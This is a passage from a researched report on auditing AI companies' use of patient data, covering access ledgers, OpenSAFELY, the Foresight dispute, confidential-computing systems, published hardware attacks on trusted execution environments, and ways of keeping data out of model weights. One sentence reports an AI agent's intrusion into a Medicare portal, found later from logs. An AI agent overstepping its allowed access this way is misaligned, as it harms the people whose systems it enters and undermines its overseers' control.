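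DeepMind processed the data on the hospitals' instructions and already logged each time its systems received or accessed the data. Under the plan that Suleyman and Laurie described, its software would also enter each use of the data in a Merkle tree. One entry might record that the software had checked a blood test against the NHS's kidney-injury algorithm. Hospital staff would follow the entries in real time on a website, search them for particular kinds of use, and set alarms for anything unusual.

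Suleyman and Laurie saw no need for a blockchain, which takes a lot of computing power, because hospitals or national bodies would verify the ledger. They planned to build on Trillian, an open-source project for verifiable ledgers. Laurie had experience with this kind of work, having created Certificate Transparency at Google, Quartz reported.

Patients would not have had access to the logs at first. Suleyman told Quartz that DeepMind's job was to help the hospitals govern their data and that opening the logs to patients was "a bit early". Patient groups may also have no right to see identified records, so to check the ledger they would need summaries, for example of whether anyone had run machine learning on a certain dataset. Those summaries must not reveal patient data either. When Quartz asked what would happen if an unchangeable entry turned out to be wrong, Suleyman left that to the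 hospitals' existing procedures for errors.

A more basic weakness of the plan was that DeepMind's own software would have written the entries about DeepMind's conduct, so someone would have had to rule out unlogged access by any software in the data centre. That is a much bigger job than the test of one small component that Anderson had recommended. Even then, the ledger would have covered only DeepMind's part in moving records between hospitals, other IT systems and patients' own devices. To close these gaps, Suleyman and Laurie suggested adding audit information to FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.

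DeepMind hoped to have the first parts working in 2017 and told Quartz that the system would be in use that year. It is unclear whether any hospital ever used it. The plan usefully describes what such a ledger would need, but it provides no evidence that one works in practice.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY sends the computation to the data on a national scale. The University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed it for COVID-19 research, according to NHS England's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* (2025). It works on the records of England's GPs (family doctors), which stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies that run the GPs' record systems. Researchers can't browse or download the records.

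Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with kidney disease were more likely to go into hospital with COVID-19. They write a program that selects the relevant patients and compares the groups. They test it on dummy data, which is invented but has the same layout as the real records. When the program works, they submit it, and it runs on the real records without the researcher's involvement.

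OpenSAFELY adds each such job to a public log of which project ran which code and when. The researcher can take the results out of the secure environment and publish them only after trained staff have checked that they don't identify anyone.

OpenSAFELY's log is more informative than an ordinary access log, which might show only that someone read 40,000 records for kidney research. It records which program read the data each time, and researchers must eventually publish their code. If a project on kidney disease also selected patients by their history of abortion, anyone able to read the code could see this. This gives outsiders some way to check the purpose, although few patients could do so themselves.

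Keeping the data in place makes research less convenient. If a program fails because of one badly formatted record, the researcher can't open that record to see what is wrong. Dummy data helps researchers find mistakes in a program, but it isn't useful for exploring what to study because it doesn't contain the real patterns in people's health.

By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY for over 200 projects, which had led to over 100 published outputs, according to the platform's website (OpenSAFELY, 2026). For most of that time they could study only COVID-19. The health secretary, Wes Streeting, then issued legal directions for GP practices to join a wider service, according to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*. In February 2026, the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, announced that researchers could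 apply to study other subjects (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026).

NHS England controls the data and decides which projects to approve. It now charges £25,000 for what OpenSAFELY's *Onboarding new users* describes as an annual licence. In January 2026 OpenSAFELY's oversight board heard that over 80% of practices had agreed to activate the new service and that a few pilot projects were testing it. NHS England's contract for the service was due to expire in November 2026, and the team was trying to speed up the renewal.

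The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of GPs support OpenSAFELY. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, also supports it, as NHS England's *OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* notes. All three objected in 2025 when they learned about another project that used GP records in a secure environment.

### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on data from about 57 million people in England. The data covered over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, from November 2018 to December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

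The training took place in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers work on records from which NHS England has removed direct identifiers such as names. Neither the records nor the trained model could leave. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power and, according to NHS England, had no access to the records or the model. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England also said a member of its staff had to check any results before they left.

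A public announcement on 7 May 2025 made the project widely known. According to Digital Health, a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of GPs then complained that nobody had told it the training data included GP records collected for COVID-19 research. It asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025), from the group that advises it on data access, record that NHS England paused Foresight and that its data protection office began a review.

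NHS England replied that an advisory group of GPs had reviewed the agreement under which the researchers got the data. That seems to be true, but the reviews took place in June 2020 and July 2021, according to the minutes of the next meeting, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025). Foresight began in 2023, according to a complaint by the campaign group medConfidential, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). So the GPs had reviewed a broad agreement for research on COVID-19 and other health conditions about two years before the AI project under it began.

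The complaint also says that NHS England's public register of data uses listed only the broad agreement, not Foresight. The research institute Health Data Research UK had apparently approved the project through its own procedure and described it on the website of one of its centres. medConfidential is a hostile source and not always accurate. It wrote that NHS England's advisers had declined to support most of the other projects waiting under the agreement, but the minutes show that they declined to support four of the eight. Still, the GPs' surprise fits its account of how little NHS England had made public.

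The doctors objected that NHS England had permitted a use of the data they didn't know about. Nobody in the dispute claimed that records had leaked, and a perfect log of the researchers' access would have shown approved people reading approved data. A public log like OpenSAFELY's would have let the doctors object in 2023, before the researchers trained the model, if someone had read it.

They might still have disagreed about whether Foresight was allowed. The GP data could be used only for COVID-19 purposes, and the advisers had to apply this rule to the eight waiting projects. Most advisers thought COVID-19 was not central enough to a study of prescriptions for stroke survivors before and during the pandemic, but two were willing to support it if the applicants could justify the link. Software that checks whether a request is labelled "COVID-19" can't settle whether the project deserves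 the label when experts disagree.

medConfidential also disputed that removing names had made the records anonymous. The dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who knew them could find the rest of her medical history. The restrictions of the secure environment reduce this risk, but a trained model may carry some of the same information in its weights. According to the complaint, the project had not assessed how it would prove that Foresight contained no personal data. A member of staff can check a table before it leaves, but can't read through several gigabytes of weights.

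The outcome of the review is unclear. NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited in July 2025, says the project is paused. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record that the advisory group heard an update in a confidential session. In September, someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about the model. The ICO withheld part of it, according to its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

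### What results can reveal

Even a small table of results can reveal a patient's record. If it shows that one person under 30 at a village practice has HIV, the neighbours may be able to work out who it is. Checkers therefore remove small counts before releasing a table.

Checking each table separately doesn't help when someone combines tables. Suppose one table shows that 43 patients at a practice have HIV, and another shows that 42 do, excluding anyone born on 3 March 1961. Both numbers are large enough to publish, but anyone who knows the one patient born that day can work out that the patient has HIV. To catch this, a checker would have to compare each new table with every earlier one. A malicious program could also hide data in an innocent-looking result, for example by encoding a patient's blood test result in the last decimal places of an average.

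Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each result. Let *D* be the hospital's data and *D*′ the same data without one patient. A method *M* of answering queries is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. In words, including or leaving out one patient can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most exp(ε). The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that patient.

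When asked "how many patients have HIV?", the interface can add noise with an average size of 1/ε to the count. With ε = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 patients on average, which hides the difference between 43 and 42. Including a particular person in the data makes no answer more than about 10.5% more likely.

But an attacker could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cancel out most of the noise. The interface therefore also needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the sum of the ε values of all queries. A hundred queries at 0.1 add up to 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. If the hospital sets the budget at 1, the interface answers ten such queries and refuses the eleventh.

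The noise makes little difference to a count of 40,000 people but can make a count of 12 useless, so it affects research on rare diseases most. When researchers share a budget, each query one of them runs leaves fewer for the others. Somebody also has to set the total budget by judging how much risk to patients the research is worth.

The method does not work for the kidney alerts, because it makes the answer nearly independent of any single patient, and an alert has to depend on the patient it is about. For alerts, the hospital can only restrict the format. A yes or no for each patient reveals much less than a paragraph written by the AI system.

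### Copies, and use after reading

The interface can log only the requests that reach it. Hospitals also keep backups, copies of the database for testing and reporting, and caches (temporary copies that speed up repeated requests), all of which can be read without going through the interface. If the kidney program caches a result at 09:14 and uses it again at 11:30, the log shows only the first reading. Staff also copy data into spreadsheets, which DeepMind's ledger wouldn't cover. A clinical information analyst, commenting on Digital Health's report about the ledger, pointed out how many clinicians rely on Excel to analyse patient data.

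The hospital can close some of these gaps. It can run every job in a fresh environment and wipe that environment afterwards, which removes the caches. It can encrypt the backups and keep the key in the interface, so anyone who wants to read a backup has to make a request. Spreadsheets are harder to deal with, because staff often have a good reason to make them.

The log also can't show what a program did with a result after reading it. This matters little if the program ran on an isolated hospital machine and could send out only a yes or no. If the program ran on the company's servers, the entry for 09:14 would look the same, but the company might have kept the result and used it for something else.

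Sometimes the data still has to go to the company. The company may refuse to hand over its model because the hospital could copy the weights, or the hospital may lack machines powerful enough to run it. Even NHS England needed Amazon and Databricks to train Foresight.

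## Computation that keeps no data after it answers

When a hospital has to send blood results to a company, it would like the company's machine to work out the answer and then keep nothing, which is called stateless computation. Any company can promise this, so outsiders need a way to check. Probably the best-documented attempt to provide one is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

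For now, an AI model has to run on unencrypted data, so encryption doesn't solve the problem. The user has to trust whoever built the hardware. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's system by the security firm NCC Group, they can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks.

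### Trusted hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps out other software, including the hypervisor, the program a cloud company uses to run many customers' systems on one machine.

Attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which software is running, works roughly like this on an AMD processor:

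1. AMD vouches for a key that is unique to the processor. Anyone can confirm this with AMD's public key.
2. When the company starts its program in the TEE, the processor computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The processor signs a report with its own key. The report contains the measurement and a public key whose private half stays inside the TEE.
4. The hospital checks the signatures and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved software.
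5. If it finds the measurement, the hospital encrypts the blood results with the public key from the report, so that only the program in the TEE can open them.

The hospital then knows which program will receive the results, but it doesn't yet know what that program does. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A program that emailed every blood result to an insurer could still produce a valid attestation, so somebody has to read the measured code.

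### A request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose a patient asks their iPhone to summarise a long letter about their kidney disease, and the phone needs a larger model than it can run. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens next:

1. The phone asks for machines that can do the job. It sends only the information needed for routing, along with a single-use credential that shows the request is valid without showing whose it is. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
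2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads the work across machines, returns a small group that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks each machine's certificate and attestation. It rejects any machine whose measurement doesn't match a release in Apple's public append-only log.
4. The phone encrypts the letter so that only the approved machines can open it. The load balancer passes it on without being able to read it.
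5. One of the machines decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns the summary.
6. The machine deletes the data associated with the request.

The check in step 3 matters most because it happens on the patient's phone. To run a version that kept the letters, Apple would have to list that version in the log, or phones would not send anything to it. But Apple also supplies the phone's software, so the patient is relying on Apple to have programmed the phone to block unlisted versions.

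### How Apple enforces its five requirements

Apple calls its requirements stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency.

Apple adds two safeguards to the deletion in step 6 to make the computation stateless. The system periodically replaces the areas of memory that handle user data, in case any data remains there. The machine also encrypts its disk with random keys that it never saves, so whatever it wrote there becomes unreadable at the next restart, even if the deletion code has a bug. Between restarts, the patient depends on the software to delete data properly.

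"Enforceable guarantees" means that technology must enforce each promise, because outsiders can't check whether staff follow a policy. Each machine runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add code while the machine is running. Load balancers and similar equipment are hard to analyse fully, so Apple never gives them the keys to user data.

In an ordinary cloud service, an engineer can log in during an outage and copy whatever seems useful. Apple prevents such privileged access by leaving remote login and debugging tools off the machines. Instead of general-purpose logging, the machines can send out only log entries and performance figures in formats Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance.

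Non-targetability means that an attacker who wants one person's data should have to attack the whole system, which people would probably notice. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor further checks at the data centre. An attacker who takes over one machine anyway can't route a chosen patient's requests to it, because the load balancer isn't told who sent them. Apple adds that statistics on the load balancer's choices could reveal whether an attacker had rigged it. The security company Trail of Bits doubts this in *PCC*, a commentary published in the week of Apple's announcement, because an attacker with that much control could probably fake the statistics too.

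To provide verifiable transparency, Apple publishes the measurement of every production release in the log and makes the software available for inspection. In October 2024 it added a security guide, some of the source code and a simulated PCC machine that researchers can run on a Mac, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. It also offered $50,000 to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

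Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. During that time, phones may send data to a program that nobody outside Apple has read. Apple can't later give researchers a version with the objectionable code removed, because the original program's measurement is already in the log. But if the original program kept patients' letters, researchers would find out only after it had done so.

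Apple also pays for outside audits of how it sets up and protects the machines. It has published four reports, each covering up to a year. The first period ended in July 2025 and the latest in April 2026. The auditors give no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports don't show what the model does with a letter.

Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple designs the chips and effectively owns the attestation keys, so users have to trust one company for the hardware, the software and the statement connecting the two. Trail of Bits also noted that the stateless promise can hold only for inference, which means running a finished model. Training a model on the letters would leave some trace of them in the weights, even if the machine deleted the originals. Apple's description of PCC mentions only inference, but outsiders who want to confirm that PCC still does nothing else with the data have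 to check each new release for training code.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports. Apple had built its new models using technology from Google's Gemini models. It now sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, to NVIDIA chips on Google Cloud.

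Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps all five requirements, but Apple no longer makes the hardware that enforces them. Intel and NVIDIA supply the TEEs, and Google's Titan chip helps verify that each machine starts with the right software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google also developed open-source software for the layer beneath the TEEs, so that outsiders can inspect it too.

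Because Apple doesn't own the machines, it added two safeguards, including an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed. InfoQ (2026) takes this as a sign that Apple deeply distrusts the infrastructure it rents, since Apple could have relied on Google's attestation.

The other safeguard covers any component that could leak user data if compromised. Its software attestation must trace back to at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a key or chip that the rest of the check depends on. If someone stole an attestation key from one vendor's chip, the other vendor's attestation should still expose the false machine. This partly addresses Trail of Bits' doubt about Apple owning the attestation keys, though Apple still decides which software its phones accept.

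The protections weren't all in place at the start. Apple said it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" over the summer preview, but it didn't say which ones were missing. It also promised to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in 2026. It is unclear whether the set is now complete.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google released Private AI Compute in November 2025. It also uses TEEs, deletes user data at the end of a session and sends requests through relays that hide the user's IP address. It differs mainly in who checks the servers.

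According to Anderson and colleagues, the user's phone comes with a public key. Google's internal key store lets a server use the matching private key only if another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the server, whereas an iPhone itself compares the measurement with a public log.

Google publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any requests, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). An outsider can tell from a hash alone that Google has changed a program, but not what the program does. Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of the code and programs available.

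Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They didn't examine the underlying AMD-based platform or the phone apps. The most notable problems they found had low ratings. One was that an attacker might be able to identify a user by comparing the timing of messages passing through the relay. Google replied that this would be difficult because so many people use the system at once.

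Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google. If Google as an organisation decided to read users' data, it could have Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. They consider some such power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model. That seems right about the chips, but a public log that the phone checked itself would probably still help, because Google would then have to hide the copying in hardware or list the modified program where others could find it.

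### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. But Meta's AI model has to read them when a user asks it to summarise 200 unread messages from a group chat. WhatsApp's Private Processing system sends the messages to a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Meta's servers, which use AMD processors and NVIDIA chips.

Meta has one outside company, Fastly, run the relay that hides who is asking, and another, Cloudflare, keep the log of approved software. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by NCC Group for Meta, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) judged that Meta couldn't target an individual user without colluding with one of these companies. The hospital could benefit from the same split if a firm it chose kept the kidney company's log.

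The reviewers spent 115 working days on the system and confirmed that it didn't keep user data after processing. They also reported 21 problems. One was that the WhatsApp app accepted proof that a program was in the log without checking how old the proof was, so an attacker could have kept using an outdated version with known flaws. Another was that Meta supplied an encryption key that users should have got from an outside party. Meta fixed 16 of the 21 problems, including these two.

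Trail of Bits also examined the system before launch and found 28 issues, of which it rated eight as high severity, according to its review summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). Several of them would have let an attacker read messages while attestation still succeeded. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains some of the causes:

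- The system loaded some settings after the processor had measured the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load extra code that recorded every message, and the measurement would have stayed the same.
- The phone accepted the processor's own claim about which security updates it had. An attacker who controlled an outdated processor could have lied about this. The phone now checks the claim against a certificate signed by AMD.
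- The attestation contained nothing to show that it was new. Someone who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server. Each attestation now includes a random number from the user's phone.

Meta fully resolved 16 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and explained why it left eight minor ones unresolved. The two reviews highlighted different serious flaws in much the same system, so they probably missed others.

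Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and others later found another weakness in the connections that combine encryption with attestation, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). An attacker could divert a connection so that the user checked a genuine server but sent the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Private Processing.

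### Reading the software

Publishing the software does lead people to find flaws in it. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described one in the program that sets up a PCC machine when it starts. The program unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up, so an attacker who could supply the machine's configuration could overwrite other files with full administrator rights. The researcher used this flaw in Apple's simulated machine to redirect the machine's operating data to his own server, and Apple paid him $150,000.

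Apple's published source code contained an empty function for validating part of the configuration. Attestation can't detect such an omission, because the faulty program is the one Apple approved. The researcher could find it only because Apple had made the program available.

The case supports Apple's decision to publish, but it also shows how much work remains for outsiders. PCC includes an operating system and the software that runs the model, and Apple keeps releasing new versions. A hospital could hardly review each one itself, so it would rely on independent researchers, perhaps encouraged by the bounty, to have looked at the right part. Bakos Lang and colleagues thought that fully verifying Private Processing would require Meta to open-source all the code and cover all of it by attestation.

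### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken into the TEEs that Intel and AMD build for cloud servers. In some of the attacks, the attacker needs control of the machine's system software and physical access to fit a small circuit board between the memory and its slot. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, uses a board costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop, published in September 2026, uses a board costing less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

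TEE.fail exploits how these processors encrypt memory. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted version, so someone watching the memory traffic can spot repetitions and work out secrets from them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and an earlier attack, Battering RAM. Fixing it would require changes to the processor.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found in *DDRop* that the processors can't detect whether encrypted memory is up to date. Without needing to read the encrypted data, an attacker can discard a change on its way to memory, and the processor will keep using the old contents.

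Both attacks undermine attestation as well as secrecy. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, and said an attacker could use such keys to run AI programs on NVIDIA hardware without any TEE protection. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestations on Intel's TEE, while DDRop had more limited effects on AMD's.

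A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen patient record, because whoever holds it can pass off an unprotected machine as a safe one. A list of approved machines reduces this danger. If the kidney company's machines are listed individually, a key from a second-hand server shouldn't be accepted. Apple's ledger of Google hardware could serve as such a list. Trail of Bits reports that Meta had to add controls on which processors its system would trust.

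Intel and AMD responded to both attacks by saying that their TEEs are not designed to withstand physical access. According to SC Media, neither company planned a fix for TEE.fail, and the DDRop researchers say that a simple software update can't fix the vulnerability they found.

The companies' position is consistent but awkward for the hospital. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the company that houses a cloud machine usually also runs its hypervisor. AMD's design assumes that this company might misuse the hypervisor but won't tamper with the memory slots. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres make physical attacks harder, but if the kidney company owns the data centre, the guards work for the party the hospital wants to check. The hospital would be safer if another firm housed the machines. Apple has roughly this arrangement with Google, whose staff can reach the hardware while Apple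 controls the software and keeps the ledger.

Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which a malicious cloud company alters how an AMD server starts up. The company can then read protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD has listed firmware updates for it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the same TEE with similar results.

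These attacks are more troubling than the physical ones because the TEE is supposed to withstand a malicious cloud company. AMD can issue updates for such flaws, and an auditor can require them, but checking that a machine has them isn't always reliable. For one older generation of AMD processors, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys using only software. Anyone with that secret could presumably make the machine report updates it never received.

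### No record of the request

Suppose the kidney program misses an injury on 3 March and the patient's family asks why. If the system was truly stateless, the company has no record of which results the program received or what it answered. An auditor can establish which software the machines were running and how it generally handles results, but that evidence doesn't show what happened in this case.

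Attestation is often better evidence than a log about whether the system kept copies. A log of 40,000 readings can't rule out another that nobody recorded, but if the attested software has no way to keep data, that applies to every request it handles. Attestation is nearly useless to the family, because they want to know what happened to one patient.

The company loses information too. Trail of Bits warned that Apple's restricted logs may not let its AI teams notice when new data starts to differ from the model's training data. If a hospital's new laboratory equipment gave slightly higher results, the kidney program might become less accurate without the company noticing.

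The user can keep a record instead. According to Google, Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in a log that the owner can open. The hospital could go further and store the results it sent, the answer it received and the attestation it accepted. This adds little privacy risk, since the hospital already has the results. The family's lawyer could then see what the hospital gave the program on 3 March, provided the hospital kept the record honestly.

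A record on the user's side is less useful for checking what an agent did, because much of an agent's work happens between the request and the answer. OpenAI traced its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal by reviewing old runs, which it could not have done if the agent had run on machines that kept nothing. Apple's expansion to Google Cloud is partly for tasks in which the AI system uses tools. If such a system did something harmful during a task, the user might have only its final answer as evidence.

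## Keeping data out of the model's weights

If the kidney company trains a model on the hospital's blood results, it can delete every file afterwards and still benefit from the data. Training consists of many small steps. In each one, software takes a batch of records and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on them:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η × (average of *g*(*w*ₜ, *x*) over the records *x* in the batch)

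Here *w*ₜ is all the weights after step *t*, the gradient *g* gives the direction in which the error on one record rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Patient 4071's result may shift millions of weights very slightly, and every later step starts from the shifted weights, so nobody can identify afterwards which part of the model came from that patient.

Training a model on data also makes an access log less useful. The log lists the reads made during training. If the model later uses what it learned from a record to answer a question, it doesn't read the record again, so the log has no entry for that use.

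The usual way to let a model use documents without training on them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection and adds the matching passages to the model's input. RAG keeps a document out of the weights only if the company never trained the model on it. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard model with RAG still has factual knowledge in its weights. Deleting a document from the collection doesn't remove its contents from the weights if the model also learned them in training.

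### Permitted text in the weights, the rest in a datastore

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) divided text by legal risk. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on text that was out of copyright or under permissive licences, such as court decisions and open-source code. They put riskier text, such as news, recent books and clinical notes, in datastores that the models search only when they are in use.

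The most effective version of SILO predicts the next word in two ways and blends the results:

1. In advance, software goes through the datastore and saves, for each word, a list of numbers representing the text before it.
2. When the model is writing, software represents the text so far in the same way and finds the closest matches.
3. The words that came next in those matches give one set of probabilities, and the model's weights give another.
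4. The final probability of a word is λ × (probability from the weights) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the datastore), where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the text so far is "the patient's creatinine was". If the weights give "high" a probability of 20%, the datastore gives it 80% and λ is 0.5, the final probability is 50%.

Min and colleagues measured SILO's perplexity on eight kinds of text that were mostly unlike its training data. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. SILO averaged 19.0 without a datastore and 12.0 with one. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text, averaged 11.3. On clinical notes, the datastore reduced SILO's perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, below Pythia's 13.1.

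The result for clinical notes is encouraging for the hospital, but the comparison gives SILO an advantage because SILO could search a datastore of the same kind of text as each test, while Pythia had no datastore. Pythia does better than SILO when both have one. Searching the datastore also makes SILO considerably slower.

To test the effect of removing data, Min and colleagues measured how well SILO predicted each Harry Potter book when the datastore contained the other six. The average perplexity was 12.9. When they removed those six books, it rose to 16.5, close to the 17.4 that SILO scored with no datastore. The small remaining benefit presumably came from other books in the datastore.

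An auditor can therefore see which passages the software matched, and a deleted passage can't affect later answers through the datastore. The weights still contain whatever the model learned from the permitted text, and Min and colleagues didn't filter personal information out of that text. For example, a court decision about a patient's treatment may be free of copyright and still reveal that the patient has kidney disease.

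### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

A model can also train on a text without training on the facts in it. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained this way, now called limited memory language models. For example, if a sentence gives Napoleon's date of birth, software marks the date before training as the answer to a lookup, "Napoleon, birth date", and copies it into a database. The model trains on producing the lookup and the rest of the sentence. Training ignores the model's errors on the date, so it does little to store the date in the weights. When the model later writes about Napoleon, it produces the lookup, and software fetches the date.

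Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model on these examples to mark the rest of their Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. They had a model with 382 million weights write biographies and scored it based on the share of its claims that a trusted source supports. It scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.

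They also tested deletion on TOFU, a standard benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. After they removed the database entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model's answers about that material and those of a model that had never trained on it. This is good evidence that the deletion worked, though the test could have missed a real difference. The model's other abilities didn't suffer.

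Switching off the whole database gives a less reassuring result. The model's score on a test of completing factual statements fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. Some of the remaining correct answers are probably good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights. One likely reason is that the marking software misses some facts, so the model trains on them as usual.

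Feldman and colleagues extended the design in July 2026. Their database can store any short piece of text and links each entry to its source document. Their largest model has 360 million weights and can use a database of 2.2 billion entries. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of hard factual questions, it scored 21.7%, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Its score was about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the benchmark is meant to test what models have in their weights, so a model with a database has a large advantage. Without the database, its score fell to 0.5%. On a test of completing factual statements, its score fell only from 54.5% to 33.3% without the database, so this model's weights also contain some facts.

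The model's lookup requests are harder to check in the newer design. In the 2025 version, the model writes its request in words, so an auditor can read both the request and the result. In the 2026 version, the request is a list of numbers taken from the model's internal state. If the system fetched another patient's blood result, the auditor could see whose result it was but not what the model was looking for. This could matter often, since Feldman and colleagues found that incorrect retrievals caused most of their largest model's errors on one set of questions.

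Both projects used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, and it is unclear how well the method would work at that scale.

### A separate module for each data owner

Some tasks need more than looking up passages or facts. A hospital might want a model to learn the general patterns in its records, which requires training. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the results of such training in a part of the model that can be removed later.

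Every data owner starts from the same public model. The hospital copies some of that model's layers to make a module, and trains the module on its own machines while the public model's weights stay fixed. It sends the company the module instead of the records. The company combines all the owners' modules, and a component called a router determines which ones process each word. Because every owner trained alongside the same public model, the modules work together without anyone pooling the data. If the hospital withdraws, the company removes the hospital's module and the matching part of the router.

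Shi and colleagues combined a public module with seven others, trained on data such as news, code and academic papers. The combined model averaged 52.4 across a wide range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its other scores hardly changed.

In a test of how much separation lowers performance, a smaller version with four modules scored an average of 47.8. A model trained on all the same data without restrictions averaged 51.5, but needed about twice as much computing. With the same computing and half the data, the unrestricted model averaged 46.3. Separation therefore lowered the average by about four points when the unrestricted model could use the extra computing, but did not lower it when both models used the same amount.

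The hospital can withdraw all its records together this way, but to remove only patient 4071's record, it would have to retrain its module without it. The hospital could do this itself, so it wouldn't have to trust the company's account of the retraining. It would still need evidence that the company had switched to the new module, such as an attestation of what the machine had loaded.

Removing a module may also leave slight traces of it in the router. In an optional last step, Shi and colleagues adjusted the whole router with all the modules in place, so its settings for the remaining modules could reflect one that is later removed. An owner who wants to be able to remove a module completely should probably insist on skipping this step, which raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4.

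The module itself can reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to get the rest of each one. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not trained on them. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained module.

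### One deletion request, two ways

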